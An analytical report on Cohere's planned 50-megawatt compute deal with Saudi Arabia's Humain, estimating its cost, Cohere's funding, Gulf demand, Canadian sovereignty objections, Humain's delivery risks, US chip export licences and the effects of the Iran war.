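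Cohere is much smaller than the companies that use those sites, and national AI projects are closer to its scale. Nvidia is working with the company Noetra on national AI infrastructure in Japan that will have 27,500 Vera Rubin GPUs, almost twice as many as Humain could run for Cohere on 50 megawatts.

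## Why does Cohere want capacity in Saudi Arabia?

Cohere has no other known source of computing power that approaches 50 megawatts. It also wants customers in the Gulf, and a state-backed partner could help it win them. Neither company has explained the choice in much detail, so these motives are inferences from Cohere's other contracts and its record abroad. The capacity may be hard to afford. At the price Cohere will pay for GPUs in British Columbia, 50 megawatts would cost more each year than Cohere's current annual revenue.

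### Cohere's other sources of computing

Cohere has historically bought computing from large American cloud companies such as Google and Oracle, according to Hemmadi (2026) in *Cohere turns to Bell’s AI alliance for more Canadian compute capacity*. It has added several newer suppliers since the end of 2024.

| Date | Supplier | Place | Size | Value | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | CoreWeave | Cambridge, Ontario | Unknown | C$240m from the Canadian government towards the cost | Unknown |
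| June 2026 | Bell, Buzz HPC and Hypertec | Merritt, British Columbia | 2,304 GPUs, or about 5 MW | C$309m (about US$220m) | 3 years, from late 2026 or early 2027 |
| July 2026 | Humain | Saudi Arabia, site unknown | At least 50 MW | Unknown | Unknown; capacity due by the fourth quarter of 2027 |
| October 2026 | Boost Run | Unknown | Unknown; perhaps 8 to 11 MW | US$525.6m | About 5 years, from the second quarter of 2027 |

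At Merritt, the Canadian telecoms company Bell provides the building and the network, and Hypertec, a Montreal manufacturer, provides the servers. Buzz HPC, a subsidiary of the bitcoin miner HIVE Digital, buys and runs the GPUs. Cohere is the customer, and the cluster will run its models for Canadian governments and companies. The Energy Mag's *HIVE Signs $220M AI Cloud Deal With Bell, Cohere* (2026) gives the deal's term as three years and identifies the chips as Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200s.

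Cohere's contract probably covers only about half of Merritt, which Hemmadi describes in a July briefing as a 14-megawatt data centre. Buzz already occupied 6.5 megawatts there, and Bell's chief executive, Mirko Bibic, told Hemmadi in June that the expansion for Cohere would be similar in size. The number of GPUs supports this estimate. At the ratio in Humain's plan for Blackwell Ultra chips, 2,304 GPUs would draw about 5 megawatts, which is also the IT power that Buzz's existing 6.5 megawatts provide, according to The Energy Mag.

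The Boost Run contract is harder to size because the companies have not disclosed which data centres or how many chips it covers. Its value is equivalent to exactly US$12,000 an hour for five years. At Merritt's price per GPU, that would rent about 3,300 GPUs, which would draw 8 to 11 megawatts depending on their generation. All of Boost Run's known sites are in the United States.

Humain's 50 megawatts would therefore be about ten times Cohere's share of Merritt, and three or four times Merritt and Boost Run combined. The Cambridge capacity could narrow the gap, but probably not by much. At Merritt's price, the government's C$240 million would rent about 4 megawatts for three years, although Cohere may have added its own money.

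The difference matters most for training. Bell Canada's *Landmark deal to further advance sovereign AI in Canada* (2026) presents the Merritt project as a place for research on AI models as well as for running them. But a training run that 16,000 similar GPUs, roughly what 50 megawatts can power, could finish in 90 days would take Merritt's 2,304 GPUs about 20 months. A developer can't wait that long, because its competitors would have released several newer models by then. If Cohere means to train much larger models, it needs a much larger cluster than any it has announced in Canada.

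That does not explain why the cluster should be in Saudi Arabia. Bell has a new 300-megawatt facility in Saskatchewan, with CoreWeave among its tenants, so Canada will have at least one site big enough. Cohere may have found that capacity too expensive or already taken, or Humain may have offered better terms. There is no public evidence for or against any of these explanations.

Compute Forecast reports that Cohere negotiated the right to end its contract with another company, Boost Run, and recover everything it has prepaid if Boost Run has not delivered a minimum amount of equipment by 15 July 2027. That caution makes sense because Boost Run was founded only in 2024. Humain is even younger, so Cohere would have good reason to ask it for a similar right.

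### What 50 megawatts might cost

The Merritt contract is the best available guide to the price because its value and number of GPUs are public. Dividing C$309 million by 14 megawatts gives about C$22 million per megawatt, or C$1.1 billion for 50 megawatts. This estimate is probably too low because it spreads Cohere's payment over power that Buzz was using before Cohere signed. It also covers only three years.

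The table shows how the estimate for 50 megawatts changes with the assumption. The five-year column is illustrative because the length of any Humain contract is unknown.

| Assumption | Per year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| C$309m buys all 14 MW at Merritt | C$0.4bn | C$1.1bn | C$1.8bn |
| C$309m buys half the site, 7 MW | C$0.7bn | C$2.2bn | C$3.7bn |
| C$309m buys 5 MW of IT power | C$1.0bn | C$3.1bn | C$5.2bn |
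| Merritt's price per GPU, for 16,000 GPUs | C$0.7bn | C$2.1bn | C$3.6bn |

The 7-megawatt assumption fits if "50 MW" means power for the whole building, and the 5-megawatt assumption fits if it means IT power. Pricing by the GPU gives a lower figure than pricing by IT power because Humain's newer chips each draw more electricity, so fewer fit into 50 megawatts. Newer chips also cost more to rent, so the per-GPU estimate is probably low. A reasonable range is C$0.7 billion to C$1 billion a year, or about US$510 million to US$730 million.

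The real figure could easily fall outside that range. Merritt works out at about US$3.60 per GPU per hour, and a customer that rents seven times as many GPUs for longer would expect a discount. Humain may also accept a smaller profit than Buzz because the Saudi state wants well-known AI companies to use its data centres, while Buzz has to satisfy ordinary shareholders.

Cheap Saudi electricity would make little difference to the cost of the capacity. At an illustrative 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, running the site at full capacity for a year, including cooling, would cost US$26 million to US$31 million, about a twentieth of the estimated rent. Most of the rent pays for the chips, and Nvidia does not charge less for them where electricity is cheap.

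The largest uncertainty is how much capacity Cohere will take, since it has not announced any purchase commitment. If Cohere started with 10 megawatts, it would pay C$140 million to C$200 million a year at the same prices.

### How Cohere could pay

Cohere's revenue would not cover the cost of the full capacity today. *Cohere at $150M ARR*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates that Cohere's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its active subscriptions and contracts, was US$150 million in October 2025. Dina reports that Cohere says this figure grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026, which would bring it to about US$400 million.

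Merritt and Boost Run will together cost Cohere about US$180 million a year once both are running. Adding all of Humain's capacity at Merritt's prices would bring the total to roughly US$690 million to US$910 million a year. Cohere's revenue would pass US$1 billion by late 2027 if it grew by another 165%, but companies rarely repeat such growth from a larger base, and the revenue would also have to cover salaries.

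The customer figures also warrant caution. Cohere reports 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier, which implies it had only about 15 in late 2025. Revenue grew far more slowly, so most of the new customers must be small, unless Cohere has changed how it counts them.

About 85% of Cohere's revenue comes from private deployments, according to Sacra, so it can devote a larger share of its rented GPUs to research than developers of popular chatbots can. But that research brings in no revenue until it produces a model that customers buy.

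#### The Series E round

Investors will have to cover the difference for some years. When Cohere announced the first close of its Series E funding round on 29 October 2026, it declined to say how much of the C$7 billion target investors had committed. Its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close includes "most of it", which would mean more than C$3.5 billion if he was referring to the full target.

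News reports value Cohere at either US$20.5 billion or C$35.7 billion. These figures are consistent because the US one excludes the new money. Adding up to US$5 billion from the round gives about US$25.5 billion, or C$35.7 billion at an exchange rate of about 1.40. Cohere will be worth the higher figure only if it raises the whole amount. Even the lower figure is almost three times the US$7 billion that Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025) reported 13 months earlier.

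The companies of Schwarz Group, a large German retailer, lead the round with US$600 million. The Canadian government's share, up to US$1.14 billion, is almost a quarter of the target. Bell's venture fund and Bullhound Capital are also new investors, and Nvidia, Inovia Capital and Prosperity7 are returning investors.

At Merritt's prices, five years of the Humain capacity would cost between half and three-quarters of a full US$5 billion funding round. Cohere could afford that for a while, particularly if Humain opens the site in stages, but it could not also pay for large clusters elsewhere unless its revenue grew quickly. Before this round, Cohere had raised about US$1.6 billion in total, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026).

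Aramco's Prosperity7 is the only Gulf investor that Cohere has named, and the size of its stake is not public. Suppliers of AI computing sometimes invest in their customers, as Nvidia has in Cohere. There is no sign that Humain has done the same, though an investment would help explain how Cohere plans to pay for the capacity.

#### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha, first announced in April 2026, still appears to be awaiting regulators' approval. The merged company would keep Cohere's name, have more than 1,000 employees and run a research centre in Heidelberg.

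The companies have not published financial terms. Particle News' *Cohere to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha* cites a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt that Cohere's shareholders would own about 90% of the merged company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. If that is right, Cohere is paying mainly in shares, and the merger should use little of the cash it needs for computing.

Schwarz Group committed US$600 million as part of the merger plan. SiliconANGLE quotes a description of this as a "structured financing commitment", a term that can cover loans or conditional payments as well as a share purchase. Schwarz also owns STACKIT, a cloud business that will host the merged company's products in Europe.

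The merger with Aleph Alpha probably strengthens the case for a large training cluster, but it does less to explain why Cohere would want one in Saudi Arabia. Aleph Alpha has stopped trying to train giant models and brings mainly its relationships with European governments, so Cohere's researchers would be building models for customers on two continents. A German ministry that chooses Cohere to keep control over its data is unlikely to want that data in Saudi Arabia, and with STACKIT it would not need to send it there.

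### Customers in the Gulf

Cohere was selling in Saudi Arabia before July. Hemmadi names STC, the country's largest telecoms company, as a client and describes a wider push into the Gulf. By February 2026 Cohere had opened a Middle East headquarters in Riyadh's financial district, according to Arab News' *Canada looks to deepen economic cooperation with Saudi Arabia* (2026).

Cohere's decision to open an office in Riyadh suggests that it hopes to sell to ministries and state-owned companies, which control much of the Saudi economy. Since 2024, Saudi government bodies have, with some exceptions, stopped giving contracts to foreign companies without a regional headquarters in the kingdom. A software company that wanted only a few private customers could serve them from London or Dubai.

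Those customers often want AI that runs inside the country. Some can install North on their own servers, but others have no GPUs or no staff to maintain them. Cohere could serve them from Humain's data centre, and the data would stay under Saudi law. Hemmadi reports that Cohere recently began offering dedicated computing that it sets up and manages for a customer. Local capacity would let it sell that service in the kingdom.

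Cohere has used a similar approach in Asia, where it developed a Japanese model with Fujitsu and a Korean one with LG CNS, both large technology companies with their own business customers. Sacra links Cohere's growth abroad to those partnerships and estimates that the American share of its revenue fell from about 85% to about 55% in less than a year. A partner that already knows the local banks and ministries can save a foreign company years of building those relationships. Humain could do the same for Cohere in Arabic-speaking markets, although it also sells a rival platform.

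Still, there is little public evidence of Gulf demand for Cohere's products. STC is the only customer in the region that these reports name, and the PIF is the majority shareholder of both STC and Humain. If the Saudi government became less supportive of Cohere, the company could lose its supplier, its development partner and its best-known local customer at about the same time. Fujitsu and LG CNS do not expose Cohere to that risk, because they are separate companies in different countries.

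Ordinary sales in the region would not justify 50 megawatts either. The prospect of customers there helps explain why Cohere chose Saudi Arabia, but its need for a training cluster better explains the amount of capacity.

### The objection from Canada

Cohere markets itself to Canadian governments as a domestic alternative to American AI, and it has taken substantial public money. Canadian taxpayers might reasonably ask why the company's largest known block of computing capacity will be in Saudi Arabia.

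Making the case for Bell's Merritt project, Bibic told Hemmadi that "too much of our AI computing capacity is being served from other places." Bell leads an alliance of companies that sell Canadian AI technology, and its members generally define sovereign AI as technology that runs in Canada and always remains under Canadian control. Merritt mostly meets that standard, apart from its American chips, but Humain's data centre in Saudi Arabia would not.

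Cohere's public funding includes the C$240 million for computing, the government's stake in the Series E, and an investment by the federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada in its 2025 funding round. Cohere promised US$1.2 billion for Canadian computing infrastructure as part of the Series E investment, and Prime Minister Carney says it plans to keep its headquarters in Canada. Neither the promise nor the plan limits what Cohere may spend abroad.

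But the Canadian government has never asked Cohere to limit its business to Canada. Its 2025 memorandum of understanding with the company aimed partly to build Canada's commercial capabilities in "using and exporting AI", according to the Government of Canada. In February 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, visited Riyadh, met Humain's chief executive and cited Cohere as an example of Canadian technology companies working in the kingdom. The government was probably not surprised when Cohere and Humain announced a deal five months later.

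Cohere also has a commercial reason to expand beyond Canada. In a November 2026 release, it cites official figures showing that 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or deliver services in 2025. A developer that relied on that market alone would struggle to pay for large training runs, so it would fall further behind the American companies that Canada wants an alternative to.

Cohere answers the objection most fully in the same release, where it says it expects to spend more than C$4 billion on research, development and AI infrastructure in Canada between 2024 and 2031. It also expects to add more than 1,500 jobs there by 2031, about 1,000 of them technical, and to create more than 250 paid student positions by 2029.

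The pledge is substantial but less generous than it sounds. It covers eight years, almost three of which had passed when Cohere announced it, and it includes the Merritt contract from June. Cohere "expects" to spend the money, which is weaker than a binding promise. C$4 billion spread evenly is C$500 million a year. The full Humain capacity could cost C$700 million to C$1 billion a year at Merritt's prices, so Cohere might spend more on one Saudi data centre than on all its Canadian research and infrastructure. A steep discount from Humain, or a slow start, would reverse that comparison.

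The promise on computing infrastructure would not close the gap in capacity either. At Merritt's prices, US$1.2 billion would rent about 20 megawatts for four years, less than half of Humain's 50-megawatt minimum. Cohere might get more capacity for its money by building its own site, but it has not announced one.

The objection matters little to a Canadian ministry that only wants to keep its files in the country. It can run Cohere's software at Merritt or on its own machines, whatever Cohere does in Saudi Arabia. The objection matters more if Canada wants to be able to produce advanced models without depending on another government. A version of Command trained in Saudi Arabia could still run in Ottawa, but Cohere might not be able to train the next version if it lost access to the Saudi site. The Canadian government could have made training in Canada a condition of its investment, but there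 is no sign that it did.

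## Can Humain deliver the capacity by the end of 2027?

Humain will probably have some machines running for Cohere by the end of 2027, but it is less likely than not to have all 50 megawatts ready. To meet the date, it almost certainly has to use one of the buildings it has already started, and other customers have claims on those. It may also need the US government to approve additional chips.

### What is running and what is only planned

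By early September 2026 Humain had two computing services running in Saudi Arabia, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. One is a cloud service that government bodies and businesses already use, which runs on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The other uses AMD GPUs. The article gives no power figure for either, so it is hard to tell whether Humain has ever operated a cluster close to 50 megawatts.

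The table sorts Humain's main projects by how far they have got.

| Stage | Project | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Nvidia cloud and AMD cluster | Unknown | Live by September 2026 |
| Under construction | Data centre by Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS) | 50 MW | About March 2027 |
| Under construction | Oxagon, Neom, first part | 100 MW | From late 2027 or in 2028 |
| Under contract | MIS expansion | 200 MW | In phases, dates unknown |
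| Out to tender | Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Unknown |
| Target | All sites | 1.9 or 3 GW, depending on the report | 2030 |

The MIS data centre is the closest to completion. Zawya reports that MIS, a Saudi IT company, has a 12-month contract to design and build it for about $501 million. *MIS signs SAR 1.88 bn deal with HUMAIN* (Ismail, 2026) dates the contract to March 2026. In August, MIS and Humain expanded the project from 50 to 250 megawatts, and MIS said the original 50 megawatts were on schedule. Work on the other 200 megawatts would start "soon", according to MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal*.

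Humain and DataVolt, a Saudi developer, are building at Oxagon, Neom's industrial city on the Red Sea coast. The first 100 megawatts should be available in 2028, according to NEOM's late-August press release *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026). Less than two months later, Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported that the site would open in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027. Both dates can be right if one hall opens in late 2027 and the others follow.

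Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, may take up to 50 of those 100 megawatts. The other half would match Cohere's minimum, as would the opening date its timeline. But three months after Humain announced the Cohere deal, Arab News called Nebius the site's first customer, so Humain had apparently not assigned any of Oxagon to Cohere by then.

The Riyadh project is at a much earlier stage. In October 2026 Humain invited bids to build the Al-Saad data centre, and MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the contract at $1 billion. That is $10 million per megawatt, the same as in the original MIS contract. At that rate, a building for Cohere's 50 megawatts would cost Humain about $500 million, excluding chips.

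Humain's larger plans are too far off to help Cohere in 2027. They include a joint venture with AMD and Cisco for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, and a 6-gigawatt campus. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that a contractor won infrastructure work for the campus in September.

Humain has a short and somewhat discouraging record of meeting dates. In August 2025 Amin, its chief executive, expected data centres in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). Humain has services running, but there is no public sign that either city reached 100 megawatts on time. A much smaller opening would still have been consistent with his forecast of "up to" 100 megawatts.

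### The October plan with Nvidia

Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia gives a better idea of what it expects to install before Cohere's machines. The plan's GPUs will presumably go into some of the buildings already listed, so its 84 megawatts are already counted in those buildings' capacity.

| Part of the plan | Size | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra GPUs | 14 MW | From the fourth quarter of 2026 |
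| Vera Rubin GPUs for an unnamed US customer | 50 MW | June 2027 |
| Vera Rubin GPUs for Humain's own cloud | 20 MW | July or August 2027 |

The 50 megawatts for the US customer are probably not for Cohere. If the 20 megawatts for Humain's cloud also go to other users, the plan leaves Cohere at most part of the 14 megawatts of older chips. Humain would need a separate order.

The US customer may also occupy the building that would suit Cohere best. MIS should finish its 50 megawatts there around March 2027, and machines installed over the next three months would be ready in June, when the US customer's are due. Humain has not confirmed that it will put the customer's machines there. If it does, Cohere will have to wait for the MIS expansion, Oxagon or another site. According to EconoTimes, both Vera Rubin projects remain subject to final agreements, so the building could still become available.

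### How Humain earns money, and who has signed

A data centre owner can lease powered space to a company that brings its own chips, rent out its own GPUs, or charge for the use of models running on them. Nebius runs its own cloud, so it may well want only powered space. Humain has promised Cohere "AI compute capacity", which suggests that Humain will buy the GPUs and rent them out.

Renting out GPUs brings in more money than leasing space but exposes Humain to larger losses. It has to pay for the building and chips before it receives any rent, and the chips lose value as Nvidia releases better ones. At the prices Cohere is paying in British Columbia, Humain would lose about US$130 million to US$180 million in rent if a 50-megawatt cluster went unrented for three months.

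Saudi users alone are unlikely to fill the data centres Humain plans to build. All the data centres in the kingdom had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, according to *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). Humain's target of 3 gigawatts is more than six times that. Humain can use some of its capacity to train and run its own Arabic model, ALLaM, but outside tenants bring in money that doesn't come from the Saudi state.

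Customers also help Humain borrow. According to Nexithon Technologies, Humain's lender, the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), normally completes a loan only once customers have contracted for at least half of a project's capacity or are in advanced negotiations. An agreement with Cohere could count towards that half. This may be one reason for Humain to announce customers before it has settled every term with them.

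Most of Humain's announced customers have not, as far as the public record shows, made firm commitments:

| Customer or partner | Announced capacity | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 500 MW | Deal signed by November 2025; progress since then unclear |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh | Deal announced by November 2025; progress since then unclear |
| Nebius | Up to 50 MW | Preliminary framework, October 2026 |
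| Unnamed US customer | 50 MW | Subject to final agreements |
| Mistral | None | "Will explore using" Humain's data centres |
| Cohere | At least 50 MW | Humain "will designate" the capacity |

The xAI deal seems the firmest, because Fortune (2025) describes it as signed. But no price, contract length or opening date is public, so it is unclear how far the deal binds xAI. Fierce Network's *Humain plugs in to 'remarkable,' plentiful power for AI advantage* reports that AWS plans to spend $5.3 billion on a Saudi cloud region. That spending is on AWS's own business and doesn't commit it to rent from Humain. There does not appear to be a public capacity contract with Reflection AI, an American model developer, either.

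Adobe is a smaller customer, but its plans are more concrete. It is moving its AI captioning of regional data to Humain's machines, which use Qualcomm chips. TelecomTV reports that Adobe will be the first global software company to do this.

Amin was more confident in August 2025, when he told Semafor that Humain had already sold out its existing data centres and those under construction. That may have been true of the small capacity it then had, but it would not show that Humain can fill hundreds of megawatts. In September 2026, Hancock wrote that Humain could struggle to secure long-term customers while the region was at war.

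Humain is also using investment to attract tenants. Amin says that its planned venture capital fund of at least $10 billion will back only companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. Cohere would meet both conditions, but there is no sign that the fund has invested in it.

### From announcement to a working cluster

The table lists the steps from Humain's announcement to machines that Cohere can use. The durations are rough norms for large data centres and vary widely between countries.

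| Step | Usual duration | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | 3 to 12 months | No public site for Cohere, though Humain says it holds over 200 plots |
| Grid connection | 1 to 3 years | Unknown for Cohere; Humain signed a loan for grid works in November |
| Building and cooling | 12 to 24 months | Two projects under way, neither of them publicly for Cohere |
| Chips | 6 to 12 months from order | No public order for Cohere |
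| Installation | 1 to 3 months | Not possible until the building has power |
| Testing | 2 to 8 weeks | Follows installation |

Humain can work on the grid connection, the building and the chip order at the same time, but installation and testing have to come last. Technicians bring in the racks, connect them to cooling pipes and run thousands of cables between them. Engineers then test every GPU at full load for days to find faults, since a single bad chip or cable can stall a training run that uses the whole cluster.

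Installation and testing together take between six weeks and five months. To have the machines working by 31 December 2027, Humain needs a finished hall with power by some point between the end of July and mid-November 2027. MIS promised to build in 12 months, which is fast. At that speed, construction had to start between the end of July and mid-November 2026.

A building that Humain starts in December 2026 or later will therefore probably miss the date. If Humain awards the Al-Saad contract in January 2027 and the builder takes 12 months, Cohere could start using machines there between about March and June 2028. The MIS expansion is more likely to meet the date if work began in the autumn, as MIS suggested it would. Oxagon could also meet it if the October date is right and Nebius doesn't take the first hall.

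The grid connection is the step most likely to make Humain late. A contractor can speed up construction by adding workers, but large transformers often take two years or more to arrive, and the grid operator has to schedule its own work. In November 2026 Humain borrowed money for substations, transmission lines and connections to serve up to 1 gigawatt. If it had not already ordered the main equipment by then, much of this infrastructure will probably not be ready until late 2028 or after. Humain has the best chance of delivering Cohere's capacity on time at a site that already has a grid connection.

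Chips are the next most likely cause of delay, since Nvidia will still be increasing production of Vera Rubin in 2027 and Humain has promised earlier deliveries to others. Blackwell Ultra chips should be easier to get by then, though Cohere might not want the older generation. Chips also need a US licence.

Humain could still open part of the capacity by the end of 2027. A first hall of 10 or 20 megawatts would need a smaller connection and fewer chips, and would arguably satisfy the July announcement.

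### US export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the export licences that Humain needs for advanced chips.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS monitors their compliance, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). Such requirements usually aim to stop anyone from diverting chips, or access to them, to China.

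At the ratio of chips to power in Humain's October plan, the allowance of 35,000 Blackwell Ultra chips would draw about 82 megawatts. Cohere's 50 megawatts alone would take about 21,400 of those chips, more than 60% of the allowance.

The October plan would use up much of the same allowance. It covers about 27,000 GPUs, so if BIS counts each one as a single GB300, Humain would have 8,000 left. Cohere needs about 15,000 if it gets Vera Rubin chips.

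But "equivalent" suggests that BIS counts a more powerful chip as more than one. A Vera Rubin GPU does about 1.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as a Blackwell Ultra GPU. On that measure, the plan's 21,000 Vera Rubin GPUs equal 33,600 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and the 6,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs also in the plan bring the total to 39,600. Humain would pass the limit before it bought anything for Cohere.

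That estimate could be wrong in either direction. The unnamed US customer might import its chips under its own licence, which would leave Humain more of the allowance. But the chips Humain already runs have probably used part of it. Commerce may also have approved more since November 2025, although no larger approval appears to be public. Humain has certainly made other plans on the assumption that Commerce will approve more. In November 2025 it announced up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over three years for sites in Saudi Arabia and the United States, about 17 times the allowance.

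In July 2026 BIS moved the neighbouring United Arab Emirates (UAE) into Country Group A:5, a list of close US partners, and made its government and approved companies eligible for a licence exception (Federal Register, 2026). Approved UAE buyers no longer need individual licences for advanced chips. No other state in the Middle East has that status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), so Humain still needs a licence for each purchase beyond what Commerce has approved.

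Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates, an American advisory firm, told Hancock that Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement. Saudi Arabia could get one before late 2027, which would remove most of the licensing risk, but no date is public.

Having a Canadian tenant changes little, because Humain needs a licence to bring the chips to Saudi Arabia whoever rents them. According to Mondaq, BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the company they are for, or its parent, is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which includes China. Canada is not in that group, so Cohere does not trigger this second requirement. BIS might look more kindly on an application that names a tenant from an allied country.

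### Can Humain pay for it?

Humain and Infra signed two loan agreements on 8 November 2026, worth up to $667 million in total. One provides up to $293 million for GPUs that will draw about 25 megawatts, and the other up to $373 million for the grid works. Together they cover just over half of the maximum $1.2 billion in a January 2026 framework, which CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026) describes as non-binding. Nexithon reports that neither side has disclosed the interest rate, the repayment period or how much Humain has drawn.

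The GPU loan covers 25 megawatts, half of Cohere's minimum, and Humain has not tied it to any customer. Doubling the loan gives about $590 million for 50 megawatts of chips. With $500 million for the building, the total would be about $1.1 billion. The cost is probably higher, because the loan works out at only $27,000 to $39,000 per GPU, which may not cover the servers and networking as well.

Humain could afford that if Cohere were its only customer. Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash for its stake during 2026, and the Infra loans bring the total to about $3.3 billion. But the expanded MIS contract is worth more than $2.34 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and Al-Saad would add about $1 billion. Those two projects would use all of the money before Humain paid for chips.

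Humain is therefore looking for other investors. It hopes to raise a $2.5 billion fund for the 250 megawatts that MIS is building, Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi’s Humain is planning an IPO and a $2.5 billion fund*. It is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amin aims to list it in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. A share sale on that timetable would come too late to pay for Cohere's capacity.

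The Saudi state has become less willing to pay for everything itself. Hancock reports that the PIF is trying to restrain capital spending at the companies it owns and scale back its largest construction projects, on which it disclosed an $8 billion writedown in August 2025. Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that Humain's listing plan reflects pressure to rely less on the PIF. Davis also sees a problem with listing in 2029, because Humain would be asking the public to invest before most of its construction spending had taken place.

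Outside money may be hard to find. Several Saudi companies have withdrawn planned listings because of the war and volatile markets. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that the kingdom's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, $32 billion of it debt, even if developers deliver only about half of the data centre capacity they have announced. But investors are still putting money into Saudi Arabia. In early September 2026 the government received about $16.5 billion of orders for the $3.25 billion of Islamic bonds it sold abroad.

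A shortage of money is more likely to delay Humain's 2030 target than to stop the company from delivering Cohere's 50 megawatts. But if Humain has to choose which projects to finish, it will probably favour tenants that have agreed to pay. If the unnamed US customer signs a final agreement, that customer could come ahead of Cohere.

### The war with Iran

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran began on 28 February 2026. In early March drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, and another strike damaged an AWS centre in Bahrain. Hancock calls these the first military attacks to directly target and disrupt a major American technology company's data centres. Humain and Cohere announced their deal more than four months after the war began, so both companies knew that Gulf data centres had become targets.

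AWS moved its customers' work to other regions and warned that repairs would be "prolonged". Cohere would have more trouble moving its work, because its British Columbia cluster is far too small to take over a large training run. But it could keep copies of its model weights in Canada, so an attack wouldn't necessarily destroy that work.

The attacks Hancock describes were in the UAE and Bahrain, and distance from Iran gives Saudi sites some protection. Oxagon is on the Red Sea, on the far side of the country. Dammam is on the Gulf coast and much more exposed, and Riyadh lies between the two.

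The war has also disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route into the Gulf. Qatar's liquefied natural gas exports fell from about 20 million tonnes a quarter in 2025 to less than 2 million in the second quarter of 2026. Saudi Arabia is less vulnerable because it also has ports on the Red Sea. GPUs usually travel by air, but transformers and cooling equipment are too heavy to fly. Ships can deliver them to Oxagon through the Red Sea, but equipment for Riyadh or Dammam might need a long journey by road.

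The effect on insurance is harder to measure, and Humain has not published its premiums. Ordinary commercial property policies usually exclude war damage, so an owner has to buy separate cover or bear the loss. Lenders generally want to know whether the owner has this cover before they finance a building, and higher premiums would eventually raise the rent.

Humain told Bloomberg around the start of September that its construction timetable remained on track despite the war, Hancock reports. It had some grounds for this, having just expanded the MIS contract and started work at Oxagon. But the statement covered its plans up to 2034, which Humain could meet even if it delivered one customer's machines six months late.

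If the war did delay the machines, Cohere might get no compensation. Supply contracts commonly include a force majeure clause, which excuses a supplier when events outside its control prevent delivery. Qatar's state energy company has invoked force majeure to suspend gas deliveries to buyers in Asia and Europe. Humain would probably want similar protection.

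## What models could the two build, and who would control them?

Humain and Cohere will most likely adapt an existing model to Arabic instead of training one from scratch. Adapting a model would use only a small part of the 50 megawatts, so a shortage of good Arabic text, especially in the spoken dialects, will probably limit them more than computing power does. Control of the finished models depends mainly on which company holds the weights, and neither company has said which will.

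### The models each company starts with

SDAIA, the Saudi data authority, built most of the first ALLaM models from Llama 2, an open Meta model trained mainly on English. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) describes how SDAIA further trained versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on a mixture of Arabic and English. SDAIA also trained a 7-billion-weight model from scratch, which did better on exam-style questions than the adapted model of the same size. Humain later took over ALLaM and launched its chatbot on a version with 34 billion weights.

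The original ALLaM project used about 5 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. At the speeds Bari and colleagues give, that is roughly 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The 16,000 newer GPUs that 50 megawatts could power, running at 35% of their peak speed, would do the same work in a little over two days.

Cohere's Command A, from 2025, has 111 billion weights and covers 23 languages, including Arabic. *Command A* (2025) reports that the model averaged 90.1% on school-level maths problems in six other languages, about two points behind the best model tested. Cohere has also adapted a much smaller model, Command R7B, to Arabic, mainly for answering questions from a company's own documents. Yazeed Alnumay, lead author on Cohere's paper about that model, was previously a core contributor to ALLaM, so some expertise has already passed between the two projects.

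Two days before the Humain deal, Cohere released Transcribe Arabic, a free model with 2 billion weights that turns speech into text. The usual measure for such models is the word error rate, which counts the words a model gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken. Cohere (2026), in *Meet Cohere Transcribe Arabic*, gives an average of 25.87% across six collections of recordings, against 28.32% for a model from Meta and 36.86% for OpenAI's Whisper. (Cohere's figures for the six collections actually average 25.2%, which doesn't change the ranking.)

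The average combines very different results. Transcribe Arabic had an error rate of 37% on SADA, a collection of Saudi speech, and 50% on conversations in eight dialects. Some of those errors are only differences in spelling, which isn't standardized in the dialects. A company that wanted reliable minutes of its meetings in Riyadh would still need someone to correct the transcripts.

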